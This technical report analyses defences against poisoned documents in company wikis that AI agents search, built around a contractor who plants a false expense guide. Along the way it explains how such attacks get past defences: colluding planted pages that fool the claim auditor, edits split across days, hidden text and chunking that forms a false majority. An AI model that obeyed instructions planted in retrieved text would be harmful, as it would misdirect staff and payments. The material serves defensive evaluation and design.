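| Basic, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The paper emphasises that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. A company that has no such rules today would compare FIDES with the basic agent without rules, in the first row, and against that the average falls from about 84% to 50%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o, which often made mistakes with the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES rose from 41% to 68% on the travel tasks, and its lead over the basic agent with rules grew to 16 points. Both models are old, and current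 ones would probably handle variables better.

A better model would not recover all of the loss, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, and the rules are meant to prevent that when the file is untrusted. An agent that carries out procedures from a wiki would have this problem far more often than one that only answers questions.

An action can also satisfy the rules and still be a mistake. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were hidden because they were untrusted, but the amounts were visible. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The rules allowed this because no untrusted text had entered the prompt.

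### Turning documents into claims

FIDES and CaMeL protect actions. *Cordon-MAS*, from May 2026, applies a similar separation to the answer, which makes it more relevant to the false-fact version of the contractor's guide. Four language-model agents handle a question in turn:

1. The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and writes each factual statement on a structured card, with its source. "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" becomes three fields: Coltsfoot, supports, sleep.
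2. The Auditor receives only the cards and rejects claims that look risky.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from those claims and never receives the documents.

Anyone can verify the last point by inspecting what passes between the agents. It follows from how the system is wired, so it holds whatever a document contains. It does not establish that the answer is true, because a card can carry a false claim. The paper also argues that no prompt can make a model fully ignore text in its input, since every word there has some influence on the model's internal state. It presents this as an informal explanation and explicitly not as a theorem.

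Keeping false claims out is the Auditor's job, and its success is a matter of measurement. The Auditor gives each claim c a risk score

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

Here, *I* is how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and *S* is the share of claims on the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. The system rejects a claim scoring above 0.65 and certifies one scoring at or below 0.45.

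Suppose the false claim about the web form has an influence of 0.8, and the only other claim on the subject is finance's. Then S = 0 and R = 0.8, so the Auditor rejects the false claim. If the contractor then adds two more pages that repeat it, two of the three other claims agree with each false one. S rises to about 0.67 and R drops to about 0.27, so the Auditor certifies all three false claims. Finance's claim has no support, so if its influence is also 0.8, the Auditor rejects it even though it is true.

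Finance might be worse off even without an attack, because a company often states a rule on only one page. If the software counts an uncorroborated claim as having no support, it would give an influential statement from that page too high a score and block it.

In the main test, with one planted document per question, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time over five public question sets, compared with 27.5% without a defence. However, the rate can depend heavily on which questions are sampled. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it was 2.0% with one sample and 26.5% with another. The Extractor produced claims from only 28% of the planted documents, and according to the paper, a better Extractor might let more of them through.

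When several planted documents supported one another, 70.3% of attacks got past the Auditor. Attacks that presented the false claim as a recent correction succeeded 26% of the time on SciFact, even with an added check against the model's own knowledge. As with TrustRAG, such a check would help less with a company's internal rules.

When there was no attack, Cordon-MAS answered 60% of questions and declined the rest. Where the researchers scored its answers, 78% to 86% were correct, compared with 46% to 67% for an undefended system that answered everything. Prompt changes had already raised the share of SciFact questions it answered from 14% to 74%, so the refusal rate depends partly on tuning. Each question cost 2.8 times as much as usual.

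The *Cordon-MAS* paper argues that once an attacker controls enough of the sources, no check within the store can distinguish collusion from real agreement among documents that support each other. It recommends adding outside evidence, such as provenance or signatures, which the Auditor could use without a change to the design. For example, if the Auditor counted authors instead of documents, the contractor's three pages would count once.

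### Voting, with a bound

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a different approach that gives a guarantee about the answer itself. The model answers the question from each retrieved passage separately, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A planted passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but not the answers drawn from other passages.

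For a multiple-choice question, the software takes a vote. Let k be the number of retrieved passages and k′ the number of planted ones. The planted passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, so k − k′ genuine passages still vote. If v₁ is the number of genuine votes for the leading answer and v₂ the number for the runner-up, the result cannot change as long as

v₁ − v₂ > k′

The attacker can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up, which is not enough to catch up. This holds whatever text the planted passages contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

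With k = 5, the possibilities include these:

| Planted passages | Genuine votes | Lead | After the attack | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 0 | 4 | 4 to 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 to 1, one "don't know" | 1 | 2 to 2 | No |
| 2 | 3 to 0 | 3 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 2 to 3 | No |
| 3 | 2 to 0 | 2 | 2 to 3 | No |

Three planted passages out of five always defeat the guarantee, since the two genuine ones cannot have a lead of more than two.

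The bound assumes that the attacker adds passages. An attacker who edits an existing page can move a vote from the correct answer to the wrong one, which narrows the lead by two, so the original lead has to exceed 2k′. If one page is edited, a vote of 4 to 1 is safe because it can only narrow to 3 to 2, but a vote of 3 to 2 can become 2 to 3.

Ordinary questions have no fixed list of answers, and two correct replies may use different words. RobustRAG handles them by keeping only the keywords that appear in enough of the separate answers. The model then writes the final answer from those keywords alone. With a threshold of three answers, one planted passage can affect only whether keywords found in exactly two genuine answers are kept. Keywords in three or more genuine answers are always kept, and those in fewer than two never are. Certifying a question means trying every combination of the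 keywords the attacker can affect and checking that the final answer is correct each time.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten web passages per question, one of them planted, using small models from 2023. They could certify 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26% to 38% of short-answer questions. Accuracy without an attack usually stayed close to that of an undefended system. On short-answer questions, the defence cut the success rate of real attacks from as high as 97% to 15% or less. This is much better than the certified figures might suggest, because a particular attack can still fail on a question that has no guarantee. With five of the ten passages planted, the certified share fell to zero. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long.

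Certification requires a set of genuine passages and the correct answer, so a company can use it to evaluate the system on test questions but not to check whether the answer to a live question is safe.

The defence also assumes that passages are independent, which may not hold in a wiki. The software may cut the contractor's guide into three chunks about travel and count each as a vote. If it retrieves five chunks, those three could form a planted majority from a single page. The software would have to group chunks by page, or better by author, before voting, so this defence also depends on provenance. It also has difficulty with questions whose answer is spread over several passages. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage can answer, and they suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

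### Discarding the outliers

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that most retrieved documents are genuine. A separate embedding model (the encoder) processes the question alone and then together with each retrieved document. The difference between the two vectors represents what that document adds. The software subtracts the average of these differences, which removes the shared subject, and finds the geometric median of what is left, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. A minority of outliers has limited influence on this point. The software drops the documents that stand out most and keeps at most half of those retrieved, rounded up. The language model answers once from the remaining documents, without a vote.

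The theorem guarantees that no planted documents survive, under two main conditions. Planted documents must make up less than half of those retrieved, and their vectors must be clearly separated from a tight cluster of genuine ones. With k = 5, the first condition allows up to two planted documents.

The second condition is much more demanding. Part of it requires the average of the genuine vectors to lie far enough from the average of all five. The required distance depends on the largest distance between any two genuine vectors, multiplied by k / (k − 2k′), which is 5/3 (about 1.7) with one planted document and 5 with two. Genuine documents must therefore agree very closely for the theorem to cover two planted ones. The theorem assumes this separation and does not show that real documents have it.

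The experiments suggest that the condition often fails while most of the documents are still clean. With one or two planted documents out of ten, attacks succeeded less than 14% of the time. Once four or more were planted, attacks began to succeed more often than the model answered correctly. Four out of ten is still a minority, so the separation must have failed for many of those questions.

Attackers who knew the method but had no access to the encoder did slightly better than ordinary attackers (11% instead of 8% on HotpotQA, for example). Quan and colleagues say defending against an attacker who can query the encoder remains an open problem. That matters because their default encoder is freely available, and an attacker might guess which one it is.

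Discarding half of the documents can also lower accuracy when none of them is planted. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS MARCO. With Mistral 7B, the losses ranged from zero to five points.

Both methods protect the majority's answer, which may be out of date. If finance changes the mileage rate and four old pages still give the previous one, the new official page is the outlier. RobustRAG would guarantee the old rate, and RAGSentinel might discard the new page. Questions with a single genuine page have no majority to protect. Xiang and colleagues argue that when useful genuine passages don't outnumber malicious ones, even a person could not answer correctly from the passages alone. They ignore rank and date because an attacker can manipulate both. But an employee who sees two conflicting travel pages can check which one finance wrote, and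 a company's software could do the same.

### Choosing labels for a wiki

Information-flow control works without a majority, but only if the labels are correct. The threat model in Costa and colleagues gives a corporate database as an example of a confidential, trusted source, unlike the public web. That may be reasonable for a payroll system that few people can change. If a company labels its wiki the same way, the contractor's guide is trusted, the prompt stays trusted, and the software sends the salary file unless the reader list blocks it. The proof still holds, because it covers only correctly labeled text.

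If the whole wiki is labelled untrusted, every search lowers the prompt's label, and the agent can no longer take any consequential action based on what it has read. Labelling pages individually is less restrictive, but even a modest share of untrusted pages causes many refusals. If 10% of chunks are untrusted and a search returns five chunks with independent labels, the chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If 30% are untrusted, the chance is about 83%. Hiding untrusted chunks in variables, as FIDES does, avoids these refusals when the task doesn't depend on what the chunks say.

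Costa and colleagues also describe a more detailed label, which lists everyone who could have written a text. Combining two texts combines their lists. A company could then allow a payment only if everyone on the list has authority over payments. But in a wiki that all 400 employees can edit, every page would list all 400 names, so no page would meet that condition. To be useful, the list would have to come from the page's edit history, but stolen accounts and assistants' summaries can make that history inaccurate.

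For data without a reliable label, Costa and colleagues suggest assigning a default label and raising a document to trusted once a prompt-injection classifier has passed it. They warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. It could weaken severely for a wiki, since a trained classifier misses some instructions and nearly all false statements. The system could also ask the user to confirm each action it would otherwise refuse, but Costa and colleagues note that people tire of such requests and that an attacker can persuade them to agree.

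A company can avoid part of the dilemma by dividing the work between two agents. The first answers questions from the whole wiki. Its only tool is search, and its chat window loads nothing from outside addresses. The second files claims and reads only pages that finance controls. An instruction in the contractor's guide would then reach only the first agent, which cannot carry it out. That agent could still repeat the false web address, and the clerk could still type her bank details into the form.

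## Review and approval before a page can be retrieved

An approval workflow lets someone who knows the subject catch a false travel guide before publication. The workflow protects an agent only if the agent's search excludes everything the reviewer hasn't approved, and in many products that depends on a separate setting.

### Confluence

Atlassian's *Request and manage approvals in Confluence* describes the wiki's built-in approval feature. Someone with editing rights starts an approval, names the approvers and can set a due date. Each approver accepts the page or requests changes, and an activity log records every decision. According to K15t's *Workflows and Approvals Options in Confluence* (August 2026), Atlassian had announced the feature about a month earlier and was slowly rolling it out as an open beta to customers on the two most expensive plans. Until then, Confluence had page statuses,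 which only inform the reader, and companies bought approval apps from firms such as K15t.

A page can be published while its approval is pending unless the administrator of its space (a section of the wiki with its own settings) has switched on a rule that new pages need approval before publishing. Another setting restricts who may approve to at most five people per space. Without that limit, the contractor could name as approver another contractor who can edit the page but knows nothing about expenses. Atlassian describes the rule only for new pages and doesn't mention whether an approved page needs new approval after an edit, so a company should test that case before relying on the feature.

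Approvals work on Confluence pages but not on blog posts or live docs, which colleagues edit together without a publishing step. Rovo answers from all three, according to Atlassian's *Use Rovo to search for answers*. The contractor could therefore avoid the approval rule by publishing his guide as a blog post. Rovo also indexes comments, attachments, whiteboards and databases, according to Atlassian's connector page, *Confluence*.

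Drafts seem to be less of a problem. According to Atlassian's bug report *JSM Agent users can't see/edit their drafts on the JSM knowledge base*, Confluence's search does not return drafts even to the service-desk staff who wrote them. It is less clear whether archived pages can be retrieved. In *How to avoid Rovo using archived content in CHAT results?*, Schuuudi (2025) reported that Rovo's chat answered from pages the company had archived. Another customer could not reproduce this, and Schuuudi became less sure after a new test. Part of the original evidence was a reply from Rovo agreeing that it used archived content, but a language model's description of its own index is not reliable.

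### SharePoint and ServiceNow

SharePoint stores drafts as minor versions and published files as major ones. Microsoft says its crawler, the program that collects text for the search index, takes only major versions. The exception, according to Microsoft's *Draft items are not crawled in SharePoint*, is when an administrator lets any user who can read a library see its drafts, because the crawler's account can then see them too. An administrator might choose this setting so that colleagues can comment on drafts, without realising that it also lets unreviewed text into the index.

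Other companies' search products may index unapproved pages. According to *Index unapproved items*, Coveo's SharePoint connections used to collect draft and pending items automatically. Customers have had a choice since February 2020, but connections made before then still collect unapproved items by default. Liferay, which makes software for websites and intranets, says in an older support article that its index includes drafts and past versions.

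Microsoft 365 Copilot has its own index, which Microsoft's *semantic index for copilot* describes as covering text-based files on SharePoint sites that remain searchable. An administrator can test how it treats drafts by putting an invented word into a draft, waiting for the index to update, and asking Copilot about the word from an ordinary account. The same test works for pending edits, comments, attachments and archived pages in any product.

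ServiceNow, whose software runs many companies' help desks, has a more detailed life cycle. Its *Knowledge article states* lists review, scheduled for publishing, published, pending retirement and retired, among others. An older version of an article becomes "outdated" when a newer one is published. In one default workflow described in ServiceNow's *Knowledge workflows*, a knowledge base manager must approve an article, and a rejected article stays a draft. TheRocketHQ's notes, *Knowledge Base Workflows*, list another default that publishes immediately without approval, so "published" does not always mean that someone reviewed the article.

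Customers have reported seeing the wrong articles in search. dev_S, in *Draft , review and expired articles are showing in Employee center*, found drafts, articles under review and expired articles when searching by article number. The reply was to check the filter on the search source. A filter that admits only current, published articles looks like this, adapted from a reply in *Hide 'scheduled for publish' workflow state of KBs from ESC*:

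```
status = "published"
and valid_from ≤ today
and (valid_to is blank or valid_to ≥ today)
```

The dates matter because an article's status may not change when it expires. ServiceNow says that an article past its valid-to date becomes outdated, but according to a forum reply in *Clarification on Knowledge Article Moving to "Pending Retirement" State*, it disappears from the portal and keeps its published status. The filter excludes the article in both cases, which is useful because an old travel policy can mislead the clerk even without an attacker.

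A company can apply the filter when it builds the index or when someone searches. ServiceNow's *List of AI Search indexed source attributes* includes a filter condition for indexing, which keeps excluded records out of every search that uses the index. A filter at search time can reflect a change of status sooner, but each search page or agent needs its own. Coveo's *Configure query filters* gives an example filter that limits ServiceNow users to published articles. The forum advice in *Expired articles are visible in global search* is to check both places, because search in one ServiceNow workspace may include outdated articles unless someone excludes them.

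### Text that nobody submits for review

A connector can bring in pages from a system with different approval rules. ServiceNow's *Atlassian Confluence Cloud external content connector* copies Confluence pages and attachments into ServiceNow's AI search as a separate indexed source. The managers who approve ServiceNow articles do not review these pages, and a filter on ServiceNow's own articles would not cover them. If the Confluence space has no approval rule, an unreviewed page, such as a contractor's guide, can reach an agent whose owners may believe it reads only approved text.

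Attachments need the same attention inside a single product. ServiceNow lets administrators index the text of attachments and tags along with the record they belong to. A reviewer who approves an article without opening its attached PDF also approves text they haven't read.

Removing a page also takes longer to take effect when there are several indexes. Atlassian's *Rovo data, privacy, and usage guidelines* says that Rovo updates its index when someone deletes content in an app that an administrator has connected. Content that reached Rovo only through a pasted Smart Link may still appear in search results after it is deleted.

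Agents add pages too. Atlassian's *How to use Rovo* lists creating Confluence pages as one of the actions Rovo agents can take. *Knowledge Compounding* (Wen and Ku, 2026) describes Qing Claw, a system that writes its answers back into a wiki for reuse. In the paper's experiment, four questions produced one summary page and five new facts. Only one specialised agent may write to the wiki, which prevents conflicting edits but does not require a person to approve what that agent writes.

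At the same rate, 200 questions a day would produce 50 pages and 250 separate facts. Four questions are too few for a forecast, and the output should fall as the wiki covers more subjects. Still, the example shows how agents could produce text faster than people can review it. A company could let agents save drafts but index them only after approval. It would lose some of the benefit that Wen and Ku describe, since the next employee with the same question could not use the saved answer until someone approved it.

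### What a reviewer can miss

Invisible text, which the indexer extracts but the reviewer cannot see, is the easiest problem to fix. To let reviewers approve the same text the agent will read, the approval screen should show the extracted text next to the page and highlight anything that appears in only one of them. It should do the same for image descriptions, attachments and text the page includes from elsewhere.

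Small edits are harder to review. Most tools show reviewers the difference between the old and new versions, which saves time on a long page. But if the only change is one letter in the web address of a claims form, the reviewer can see the change but still has to know which address is correct. Software can help by listing every new web address, account number, email address and amount in an edit, so that the reviewer can look each one up instead of judging whether the page sounds right.

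An attacker can also spread a change over several edits. On Monday the contractor adds a section headed "New claims form", with a note that details will follow. On Wednesday he adds a link. The first reviewer sees a harmless placeholder, and the second sees only the link that the note led them to expect. Comparing the new text with the last version that a subject expert read in full would show both changes together.

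Reviewers also get little practice at spotting malicious edits. Suppose one edit in 10,000 is malicious and the company makes 400 edits a day. A malicious edit then arrives about every 25 working days. If five reviewers split the work evenly, each would see one roughly twice a year and approve thousands of ordinary edits in between. Their attention would very likely suffer.

### Approving a version instead of a page

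A page can change after it is approved, so it matters whether the company attaches the approval to the page or to one version of it. Suppose finance approves version 7 of the travel page and the contractor then adds a false paragraph, making version 8. An approval attached to the page would also cover version 8, including the false paragraph, whereas an approval attached to version 7 would not.

| Rule | What the agent can retrieve before anyone reviews version 8 |
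|---|---|
| The page stays approved after an edit | Version 8, with the false paragraph |
| Any edit cancels the page's approval | Nothing from this page |
| Approval belongs to a version | Version 7 |

The first rule gives no protection against anyone who can edit an approved page. The second keeps the false paragraph out, but lets the contractor remove finance's page from the agent's search by changing a comma. If he already has an approved page on the same subject, it may then be the best remaining match. The third rule avoids both problems, and the filter needs only one more condition:

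```
indexed_version = latest_approved_version
```

The comparison works best with a hash of the text, so that a change cannot slip in under an old version number.

Requiring approval before an edited page can be retrieved also delays honest corrections. Companies therefore need a way to withdraw a wrong version immediately, with approval required only for its replacement. Only the page's owner should be able to withdraw a version, because otherwise anyone who can edit the page could remove it from retrieval.

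Some approval apps for Confluence already let authors work on a private copy that replaces the live page only after approval. Capable's *Integration with Rovo* recommends a simpler arrangement to customers of its publishing app, which is to keep drafts and approved pages in separate spaces and give Rovo access only to the approved space. This works as long as ordinary employees cannot write directly to the approved space and nobody later gives Rovo access to the draft space for convenience. K15t suggests asking whether an app controls access before approval and restarts the approval process after an edit.

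### A deadline for unreviewed text

Some text is useful only if it arrives quickly, such as a notice that the payroll system is down. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose letting an agent retrieve a new item before its check is complete, but only for a limited time. Each item is in one of these states:

- provisional: the search can return it while the check is under way
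- trusted: it has passed the check, and the search can return it
- hidden: the deadline passed before the check was complete
- revoked: someone withdrew it after it had become trusted

A hidden item can still become trusted if it passes later, but it never gets a second provisional period. The time during which unchecked text is visible, E, has an upper limit:

E ≤ T + δ

Here T is the deadline, counted from when the item first becomes visible, and δ (delta) is the time the search takes to stop returning the item after the deadline. The limit holds even if the checks fall far behind, because a separate scheduler hides the item without waiting for its turn in the queue. When the scheduler shared the queue, a fiftyfold backlog kept unchecked items visible for 50 times the deadline.

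The researchers simulated this with 600 posts from an old collection of internet discussions and planted passages that repeated the target questions. They used a stand-in for the check that always gave the right verdict, and set the deadline at one second. The table shows the median number of times a search returned planted text when the checks had a heavy backlog.

| Policy | Planted text returned |
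|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Visible at once, no deadline | 34 |
| Visible at once, one-second deadline | 7 |
| Check before visible | 0 |

When the checks kept up, the deadline made no difference, and both of the middle policies returned planted text three times. When the checks were backlogged, raising the deadline from one second to two doubled the number of times planted text was returned, from 7 to 14.

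Checking first was the safest policy, but it delayed clean items by 6.3 seconds when there was a backlog. With the deadline, clean items appeared within three milliseconds, but all six in each simulation disappeared before their checks finished, typically for about five seconds, so an employee could find an answer, ask again and not get it.

The limit covers only unchecked text, so it does not help once the check has accepted a planted item. The researchers also replaced the perfect stand-in with an actual detector, which caught 125 of 128 planted posts of the kind it was designed for but only 4 of 64 of another kind, and refused 65 of 320 clean posts. Every planted item it accepted was still visible at the end of the test. The system can then withdraw everything from the same source, batch or item. In the simulation, each option removed all the planted text, but withdrawing by source also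 removed about 83% of the clean material at risk, withdrawing by batch removed about 43%, and withdrawing by item removed none.

These tests used automatic checks and times measured in seconds, but human review takes hours or days. Suppose employees ask 200 questions a year about travel claims, or about 0.1 per working hour. A planted guide with a one-hour deadline would come up for 0.1 questions on average, compared with four if it stayed visible during a review that took a working week. Those averages assume that questions arrive at random, but the contractor could upload his guide just before the monthly claims deadline or send the clerk a message prompting her to ask. He could also upload a slightly different copy each day, and each would start a new provisional period unless the company counted them by author.

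For most wiki pages, a day's wait does little harm, and checking before publication is simpler and safer. The deadline suits outage notices and incoming tickets better. Xu, Zhou and colleagues let the deadline depend on an item's risk, so a company could set it to zero for anything about payments.

The guarantee assumes that the attacker cannot change an item's status, its deadline, the scheduler or the record of where it came from. This assumption is reasonable if the search software keeps those records in a separate store. It fails if page editors can set the status that the agent relies on. It also fails if the agent that reads untrusted pages can also approve them, because a planted instruction could then tell it to do so.

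### The daily load

Reviewing 400 edits a day at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which is full-time work for two and a half people. If all the edits are in one Confluence space with the maximum of five approvers, each approver spends four hours a day on reviews.

A review team that is slightly too small falls behind quickly. If 400 edits arrive each day and the team has 15 hours to review them at three minutes each, it gets through only 300. After 20 working days, 2,000 edits are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven working days for review. Authors will then put urgent information into comments, chat messages or blog posts, and managers will press reviewers to approve faster. At one minute per edit, the team could review all 400 in under seven hours, but reviewers would not have time to look up an account number.

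The alternative is to review by risk. The table divides the same 400 edits using invented proportions.

| Kind of edit | Per day | Review | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about payments, passwords or access, and procedures that agents carry out | 20 | Owner of the subject, 10 minutes each | 3.3 |
| Other edits by contractors, new accounts and agents | 80 | Any trained reviewer, 3 minutes each | 4.0 |
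| Everything else | 300 | Random 5%, 3 minutes each | 0.8 |

The total is about eight hours instead of 20. In the same eight hours, a team could review about 40% of all edits if it picked them at random. Review by risk covers every edit in the first two groups but only 5% of the third, so it is better than random review at catching an attack on a payment page but worse at catching one that passes as routine. If an attacker takes over an employee's account and makes ten edits in the third group, there is a 40% chance that a reviewer will see at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and the reviewer still has to recognise it as malicious.

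Two rules would make that third group less attractive. First, the software should sort edits by content as well as location, because a sentence about a new claims form can be retrieved from a page of printer tips. Automatic screening can move an edit into a stricter group but should not move one into a looser group. Second, agents should be able to quote text from the third group but not act on it.

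### Official advice

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, covers poisoned knowledge bases in the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises companies to accept data only from trusted sources, validate documents before adding them, and audit the store for hidden content. For a job application containing instructions in white text, it recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden text. OWASP illustrates its advice with scenarios like this one and gives no measurements of how much the advice helps.

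MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the poisoning of retrieved documents as a separate technique. The entry gives security teams a common name for the attack but provides no evidence about any defence. In May 2025, American agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on AI data security that puts more weight on provenance, including hashes and signed revisions, though much of it concerns training data. David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, assumes that some planted text will get through and concentrates on limiting what the model can then do.

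The advice is sensible, but it leaves open how many bad edits a reviewer stops per hour, which a company with 400 edits a day has to work out.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

Several language editions of Wikipedia use a similar system, called flagged revisions, which hides edits by new or unregistered users from most readers until an experienced editor accepts them. The German edition introduced it in 2008. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 language editions and found the system very effective at keeping low-quality edits hidden. It found some evidence that the system discouraged people without accounts from contributing, but the effects on the overall amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most.

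That is encouraging for companies that fear review will stop employees from writing, but it is weaker evidence that review would catch a planted page. Reviewers on the German Wikipedia mainly check a revision for obvious vandalism, not accuracy, and the contractor's guide would pass that check. Studies of this kind usually judge an edit by whether other editors later undo it, so a falsehood that nobody notices counts as a good edit. The German Wikipedia also accepts established users' edits automatically, and a contractor who had worked on the wiki for a few months might well qualify.

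Wikipedia's reviewers are volunteers who choose what to read, and its articles cite sources that anyone can check. A company can require its finance team to review travel pages by a deadline, but the only source for an internal rule may be the person who made it.

A company can test its reviewers by placing harmless edits in the queue, with management's permission and a block that keeps the edits out of the live index. Some should contain invisible text, some a wrong account number, and some an order addressed to an AI system, and the company should count misses separately for each kind. If reviewers approve 3 of 20 test edits with wrong account numbers, the measured miss rate is 15%, but with so few edits the true rate could be from about 3% to 38% (at 95% confidence).
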